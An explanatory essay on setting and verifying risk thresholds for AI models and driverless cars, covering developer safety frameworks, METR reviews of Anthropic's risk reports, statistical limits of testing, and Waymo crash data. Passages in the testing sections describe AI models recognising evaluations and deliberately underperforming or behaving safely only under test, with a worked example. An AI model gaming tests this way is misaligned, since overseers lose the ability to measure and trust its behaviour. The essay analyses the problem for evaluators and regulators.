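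The code covers four "systemic" risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer normally has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer may add estimates of risk, and then has to explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

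The code does not set a maximum probability of harm, so developers choose the level, as providers do under Article 9. But a developer may proceed only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. For example, if a company considers a model dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of laboratory problems, and its tests may understate a model's ability by 10 percentage points, the company should act when a model scores 50%.

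### Three developers' policies

The table compares versions of three policies. Companies revise these documents often, so the date matters.

| Policy | What triggers action | Likelihood of harm | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No figure | Stopped tracking persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards in some cases if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
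| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | No figure | Added harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3, 2026 | Abilities such as automating AI research or helping to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Risk reports rate it in words, such as "low" | Dropped a promise to slow or stop alone; added regular risk reports |

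OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A risk threshold also needs a probability, which the framework didn't give, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only a 1 in a million chance.

Anthropic's changes have drawn the most criticism in these sources. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires the second list, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. The policy also calls for a risk report every three to six months, and for approval by senior executives, the board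 and the company's trust before big advances in capability.

Nathan Calvin, another critic, says Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Its filters for biological weapons are strict enough to miss very little, but they also block much legitimate research, and competitors advertise their filters as more permissive.

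These examples show that a company can make large sacrifices for safety without having set a numerical risk limit. They are weaker evidence of what it will do next time, because a company that decides case by case can decide differently. If outsiders know a company's limit in advance, they can at least see when the company has broken it.

A safety policy also gives no protection where the company fails to apply it. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

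### What a "low" rating rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting all its behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. Unless a company ties such words to numbers, readers can interpret them very differently. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 0.4% chance of misalignment that the safeguards would fail to contain. At 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, about six times as high. The risk of a catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model might never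 attempt one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

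A risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities holds only until those abilities grow. A bolt that meets an aviation limit will fail about as often next year if mechanics maintain it, but next year's model may be able to do things this year's could not. The company then needs either better safeguards or a new argument for the rating.

The rating also depends on tests that a model might recognise. Anthropic accepts that its models may notice evaluations more often than its researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that notices a test could underperform on purpose, and its results would look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability. This is a serious weakness in an argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited.

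Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR found similar problems with Anthropic's rating of the risks from automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

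Capability thresholds can be hard to measure too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A company that had promised to act when the rate of progress doubled could not tell from this estimate whether it had to act. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but other evaluators may disagree.

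Other evaluators can't easily repeat the work in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but it does not explain why a regulator should not see it.

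### Who should decide?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the public rather than companies should decide how much risk to accept, through elected representatives and regulators, and that engineers should only measure the risk. They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, who thought it a sign of an autocratic society when experts both measure a risk and decide whether to accept it. Because governments have not set limits for AI, companies that profit from it have set their own, and they justify looser standards by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

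A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Traditionally, engineers start from a limit and use the safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards. A company that works this way helps set the standard that it also argues it has met.

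Khlaaf and Myers West also object to tests of general ability. Aviation authorities certify a particular design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help to select military targets. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force tested general capabilities instead of applying established safety standards, and a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and had not recommended them for operational use.

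As an alternative, they point to safety integrity levels, which engineers use to state how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. A level 1 system fails on 1–10% of those occasions and a level 2 system on 0.1–1%. In the earlier example, safeguards that stop 95% of terrorist groups would reach only level 1. But these levels suit random faults better than determined attackers, who can keep trying until a request gets through.

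Koessler and colleagues give one reply to the demand for public risk limits: the probabilities are still too uncertain to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Suppose a parliament capped the yearly risk of a catastrophe from any one model at 1 in 100,000. A company could submit an estimate of 1 in a million, and an inspector would have no good way to show that the true figure was 1 in 1,000. Nuclear inspectors can at least check many of the inputs to a plant's risk estimate against records of failed pumps and valves.

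This is a good reason to use capability thresholds, but it doesn't mean companies should set them. Koessler and colleagues themselves consider regulators the most legitimate body to define acceptable risk. So the two sides disagree more about whether a numerical limit would work now than about who should decide.

Khlaaf and Myers West probably overstate how democratic the older limits were. British officials based the aviation figure partly on a round guess, and HSE wrote its tolerability bands before it consulted other industries. But those officials did not sell aircraft or run reactors, an important difference from AI developers today.

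Regulators could start by limiting what inspectors can measure. They could cap the share of dangerous requests that a filter may miss in a standard test, or require a company to run its filters on every chat, including those with contractors. Anthropic's eleven-month gap would have broken the second rule, and an inspector could have confirmed that from the company's logs without estimating the probability of an attack.

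## How can anyone show that a system meets its threshold?

An inspector can check a limit on frequent failures by running the system many times and counting the failures. Rare failures are much harder to check, because a test with no failures may mean that the system is safe or that the test was too short.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean run, the tester can rule out every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

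(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per trial. The rule also works with hours instead of trials, so showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. The 1,000 airliners in the earlier example would fly 90 million hours in 30 years. Even if none of them had the failure in question, the upper bound would be one failure in 30 million hours, about 33 times the limit.

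The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the system fails once during the test, and to 6.3 if it fails twice.

The 95% figure means that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system meets its limit. If a developer tests 20 versions, all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The test also fails many systems that meet the threshold. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of finishing it without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate has to be about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

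### Why aviation relies on more than testing

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* is the classic statement of this problem. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

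Software fails when an input exposes a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out like a bolt. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep the chance of a failure in that time below about one in a billion, its failure rate per input would have to be below about 3 in a million billion.

Engineers may be unable to show that a program meets its target failure rate by extrapolating from their progress in fixing bugs, because the remaining bugs can take too long to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

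Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. If a system that fails at the target rate receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure within about 16 months. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need more time per test, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, an operator that only follows a standard may miss risk reductions that the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle would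 require.

Aircraft designers partly solve this problem with redundancy. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 32,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could check each program's failure rate by running it for 95,000 hours without a failure, which would take 100 copies about 40 days.

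The argument is weak because it assumes that the two programs fail independently. If 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, for example because both teams misread the same requirement, the two fail together about once in 3 million hours, over 300 times as often as the limit allows. To rule this out by testing, engineers would have to run the pair for 3 billion hours, which is the testing problem that using two programs was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli therefore reject independence as a basis for claims about very reliable software.

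Aviation also relies on the software standard DO-178, which requires a rigorous development process that an inspector can trace from start to finish. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under this standard.

That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its specification required, but the specification allowed the software to push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. A careful process can show that a program matches its specification without showing that the specification is safe.

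### Counting miles

Car makers face the same arithmetic with a less extreme limit. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is lower, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

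In 2016 this distance seemed far out of reach, but Waymo has now driven further. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total at over 300 million autonomous miles, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (*Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

This does not mean that Waymo has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires those miles to be free of deaths. The fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes statistically and does not report them separately. Injury crashes are far more common, so it already has enough data to compare those.

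The national death rate may also be the wrong comparison. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place. If human drivers on the same streets had half the national death rate, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death.

A better test would allow some deaths. A fleet twice as safe as the national average has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If the test covered about 1.8 billion miles and allowed up to 12 deaths, that fleet would have about an 82% chance of passing, while a fleet no safer than average would still have only a 5% chance.

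### Tuning a system to meet a limit

Developers can also use test data to choose a system's settings. *Conformal Risk Control* (Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find a setting that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a limit. The method needs past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

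If each loss L lies between 0 and 1, and the limit is α, the developer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the total in the brackets can be at most 10, so the past losses can add up to at most 9. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the developer can allow up to 9 errors.

Suppose a hospital wants its software to miss at most 1% of cancers, and has 999 old scans that show cancer. The software misses 40 of them with a cutoff of 0.3, 14 with 0.2, 9 with 0.15 and 3 with 0.1. The hospital should choose 0.15, because the software would miss too many cancers with 0.2 and raise needless false alarms with 0.1.

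The extra 1 in the formula is the worst possible loss on the next patient's scan, since its result isn't known yet. If the old scans and the new one come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Their total loss is at most 10, so the expected loss on the new scan is at most 1%. Because the old scans determined the cutoff, a full proof also needs the condition that a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

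This is a weaker guarantee than the rule of three provides. It holds on average over the sets of 999 scans the hospital might have collected, and an unlucky set could lead to a cutoff that misses 1.5% of cancers. If the hospital wanted 95% confidence that a cutoff fixed in advance misses fewer than 1%, it could allow at most 4 misses in 999 scans.

The method also needs more data as the limit gets stricter. With 999 calibration cases, the developer can meet a limit of 0.1% only if none of them are errors, and can't meet a stricter limit even then. A limit of one in a billion would need about a billion cases.

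Both guarantees depend on future cases resembling past ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images, the old scans no longer show how often the software will miss a cancer.

### A certificate for neural networks

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI by its measured failure rate. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the system must handle, such as different levels of glare. The developer would then run a statistical test to show that the real failure rate is below the limit. The authority would thus set the limit, which the EU's AI Act leaves to the provider, and that value judgement would be separate from the engineering.

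The test, called RoMA, starts with an input that the neural network classifies correctly and creates many versions of it with small random changes. For each version, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed so that they do. If so, it uses the normal curve to calculate the chance that the network's confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a set level. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

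The developer can use the normal curve to estimate the chance of failures that never occurred in the test. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure. A score of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, so the calculated failure rate is about one in a billion, even if the developer has tried only 5,000 versions of the image.

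This is also the method's greatest weakness, because scores can follow the curve closely near the average and depart from it at the extremes. If one version in 100,000 had an unusual combination of changes that made the network fail completely, a sample of 5,000 would have only a 5% chance of including such a version. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the test would then certify an unsafe system.

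One case study divides an automatic emergency brake's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, taking into account how often a car meets each one. If each gets an equal share, and glare is present in 10% of hours, scratches in 1% and noise in all of them, the brake would be allowed to fail 3.3 times per billion hours of glare, 33 times per billion hours with a scratched lens and 0.33 times per billion hours of noise.

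The case study describes a procedure but reports no measurements from a real brake. It also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A brake can often recover from one misread image, so the developer would also have to work out how many misread images would cause a crash.

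The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a margin t at 99% confidence needs

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

samples. For a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need 73 years. The rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, needs only 4.6 billion failure-free samples, because it takes advantage of how rare the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and might stop developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

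For small networks of about 300 neurons, a slower method can calculate the exact failure rate, and RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it. When a language model received text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, but in one comparison RoMA still estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for a limit of a few per cent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

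When the scores do not fit the normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest certifying a narrower range of conditions or checking every possible input, which is practical only for small networks. The test also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

### From a cost ratio to a number of tests

In red-team tests, people deliberately try to make an AI model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer needs based on how serious it would be to release an unsafe model (a false negative) or to delay a release needlessly (a false positive).

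Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under the cost-ratio rule, she should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. The test result therefore has to lower those odds by a factor of at least 100.

Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, with an acceptable one at 0.5%. A clean run of n tests shifts the odds enough if it is at least 100 times less likely with the unsafe model:

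(0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

This needs 915 tests. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

A simpler calculation gives 459 tests for the 1% rate, since that is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.01. But this compares the unsafe model with one that never gives a harmful answer. Kaur's acceptable model sometimes does, and has only a 10% chance of completing 459 tests without one. The unsafe model has a 1% chance, so passing all 459 tests multiplies the odds that the tested model is the acceptable one by only about 10.

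The next table shows how quickly the numbers grow. In the last two columns, the acceptable rate is always half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe harm rate, per prompt | Clean tests to rule it out with 95% confidence | To shift the odds by 10 | To shift the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

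The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row. So existing suites can provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare, catastrophic ones.

The number of tests needed also depends on the regulator's initial opinion. At the 1% rate, 478 clean tests are enough if she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, instead of 50%. A developer and a critic could therefore agree on the costs and the test results but still disagree about whether to release the model.

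A requirement of 915 clean tests is impractical because even the acceptable model would meet it only about 1% of the time. The regulator should allow some harmful answers and run more tests. For example, 15 harmful answers in 3,000 tests would shift the odds by a factor of about 100, as 915 clean tests would, and the acceptable model would give 15 harmful answers on average.

Better attacks can reduce the number of tests far more. Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed attempt shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9, so three independent failures are more than enough. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, each failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to measure. A developer can estimate the success rate against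 unsafe models by letting the team attack a model known to be unsafe.

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt, not 100.

### What breaks these calculations

All these methods assume that test conditions match real use. Suppose a safety filter catches all 10,000 dangerous requests in an English-language test, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.03%. If 5% of the dangerous requests in real use are in other languages and the filter misses half of those, its true miss rate is at least 2.5%, more than 80 times the bound. Testing more English requests would lower the bound without changing the true miss rate.

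Kaur found a gap of this kind between two widely used sets of test prompts and about 9,000 real user queries. By one measure, the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most real users are not trying to cause harm, so this gap matters less than whether the test prompts resemble those of real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that would allow that comparison.

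As driverless fleets grow, they change their software and enter new cities. Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow, and combines all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data for each. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers. His model estimates a city's crash rate partly from its own record and partly from the rest of the data. Using 116 million Waymo miles in four urban areas, it gave each city's own record a weight of only 12–46%. Past miles are therefore useful evidence about a new release or a new city, but a mile driven in one city can't count as a full mile in another.

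To deal with changed conditions, Levy and Perl propose renewing the certificate after every major update and fitting the system with a monitor. If a car encounters weather outside the range its certificate covers, the monitor would trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre. The monitor works only if it detects the unfamiliar conditions.

Correlated failures mean that a test contains less information than the number of trials suggests. Testers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

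effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 915 tests give about as much information as 269 independent tests.

The effect can be much larger in a fleet of cars that share the same software. In the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars followed the same confirmation rule at once. For this hazard, the number of trials is the number of large power cuts the fleet has been through, which may be two or three in 300 million miles. By the rule of three, even three trouble-free power cuts would tell the company almost nothing about the fourth. (The exact upper bound on the chance of trouble would be 63%.)

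AI models can also undermine a test by recognising it, as Anthropic acknowledged about its own models in 2026. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts in real use, but recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and always answers those safely. It would have a 40% chance of answering 915 test prompts without a harmful answer. If it never recognised a test, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

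If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the problem. Developers cannot easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. Kaur points out that even trying the test on a model known to be unsafe can mislead developers. The test may catch that model because it behaves the same in tests as in real use, while the new model may recognise the test and pass.

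Developers can make tests look more like real use, for example by basing them on real conversations. They can also check a random sample of real conversations after release, which would expose a model that behaves well only in tests. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 299 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. But checks after release come too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

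## Is it enough for a driverless car to be safer than a human driver?

Positive risk balance is the rule that an automated system must cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Waymo's driverless cars appear to meet this standard easily for ordinary crashes. But they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed construction zones, and a crash rate doesn't count those failures unless they cause a crash.

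### A better average or a careful driver

The rule comes from an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry. In its 2017 report, the commission concluded that governments should license automated cars only if, as a minimum, the cars were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations, and its long-term aim was to prevent harm completely. A car with a positive risk balance could therefore still be unacceptable by the commission's standards.

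The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car's sensors or software are not good enough, even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera does not recognise a flare. The manufacturer has to choose a criterion for acceptable residual risk. The options include positive risk balance as well as GAMAB, MEM and ALARP, the rules that railways and British regulators use.

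Before launch, a manufacturer can only estimate the balance. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a method that adds up the risk from every traffic scenario the car may meet:

risk = Σ (how often the scenario occurs × chance of a crash × severity of the crash)

Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 miles, simulations show a crash in one of every 100,000 such cases, and each crash injures 0.3 people on average. This scenario adds 0.3 injuries per 100 million miles to the total. The total leaves out any scenario missing from the database, however dangerous it is.

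Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, which is close to a positive risk balance. It also aims for each authorised vehicle to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The second aim resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which courts apply to a particular piece of driving, so a driver who runs a red light can't use 20 years without a crash as a defence.

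A fleet can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose it has half as many crashes as human drivers but regularly fails to give way at one unusual type of junction. It has a positive risk balance, but it doesn't meet the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would not keep making that mistake.

The standard of a careful driver is harder to quantify. The EU's approval rules use a similar phrase, "competent and carefully driven", and Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt to measure it. Expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the driving, which researchers use to work out acceptable ranges for measures such as the distance to the car in front. So far the method covers only following another car on a motorway, and regulators would need similar work for many other situations and for each country's driving culture.

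### The IIHS study

The most thorough independent comparison of crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

The main difficulty in comparing crash rates was that companies had to report more than human drivers do. Until 2025, US rules made companies report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a set amount, often $1,000, and around half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

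To make the records comparable, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, incidents that were not really crashes, and two with no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted the 159 incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe."

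Waymo's cars were driving without a human driver in 64 of the 159 crashes. They had covered about 50 million driverless miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Both rates count each vehicle in a crash separately and exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver.

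| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

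The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. In San Francisco, it could be between 4% and 58% lower than the human rate.

The mix of cities makes almost no difference to the overall comparison, even though Waymo drove over half its miles in Phoenix and human drivers did much of their driving in Los Angeles. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

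The judgement about which crashes count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Waymo's rate would be 83% higher than the human rate if all 372 counted, and 88% lower if only the 25 clear cases did. Waymo would lose its advantage if a reasonable person would have reported about 128 of the 308 incidents that the researchers rejected.

This seems unlikely. Police were involved in some way in 16% of the rejected incidents across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's rejected incidents belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still more than 40% below the human rate.

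Results for particular types of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, based on three crashes, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also supports the result for rear-end crashes, without using mileage. The study used a language model to classify crash reports from all companies, then compared the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human-driven cars, the two are equally common. This suggests that driverless cars rarely cause rear-end crashes by following too closely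 or reacting late, though it can't show how often they crash.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Part of this gap does not come from better driving, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to injure. Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of crashes with human drivers and 28% of driverless crashes, or 44% when the driverless car had passengers. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity.

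Empty cars spare people from injury, which may be a real benefit, but they also add traffic. At the rates in the study, a robotaxi fleet would cause as many crashes as the human drivers it replaced if it drove about 3.2 miles for every mile they would have driven. A fleet with a lower crash rate per mile than human drivers can therefore still have a negative risk balance if it drives enough extra miles.

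The study covers only Waymo, in places where it chose to operate, with software that is now at least two years old. Waymo has since started driving on freeways and expanded to more cities. The human figures cover whole urban areas, so the San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage. Cruise, for example, which stopped its driverless service in 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes over an unknown distance.

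The 50 million miles are also too few to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the average US death rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.5 deaths over that distance. At the rate for human drivers in the study's areas, 1.1 vehicles would have been in fatal crashes, which could mean fewer than one crash because a crash between two cars counts twice. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash, but a fleet as deadly as those human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

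### Which human driver?

Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe". The human crash rates they use include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they reflect how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive.

The next table shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Only the rates for the average driver and Waymo are real. The others assume that impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers cover 10% of miles and have 40% of crashes, that modern safety equipment prevents 30% of the remaining crashes, and that a rival company's driverless fleet has one crash per million miles.

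| Benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's 1.28 compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Sober and attentive driver | 2.71 | 53% lower |
| The same driver in a car with modern safety equipment | 1.89 | 32% lower |
| Best available driverless fleet | 1.00 | 28% higher |

Each benchmark suits a different question. The average driver is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's traffic would reduce crashes. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver should compare the robotaxi with that driver. Op den Camp and de Gelder define positive risk balance against a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, which is closer to the third row. A manufacturer that claims a positive risk balance should therefore specify which human driver and car it used for comparison.

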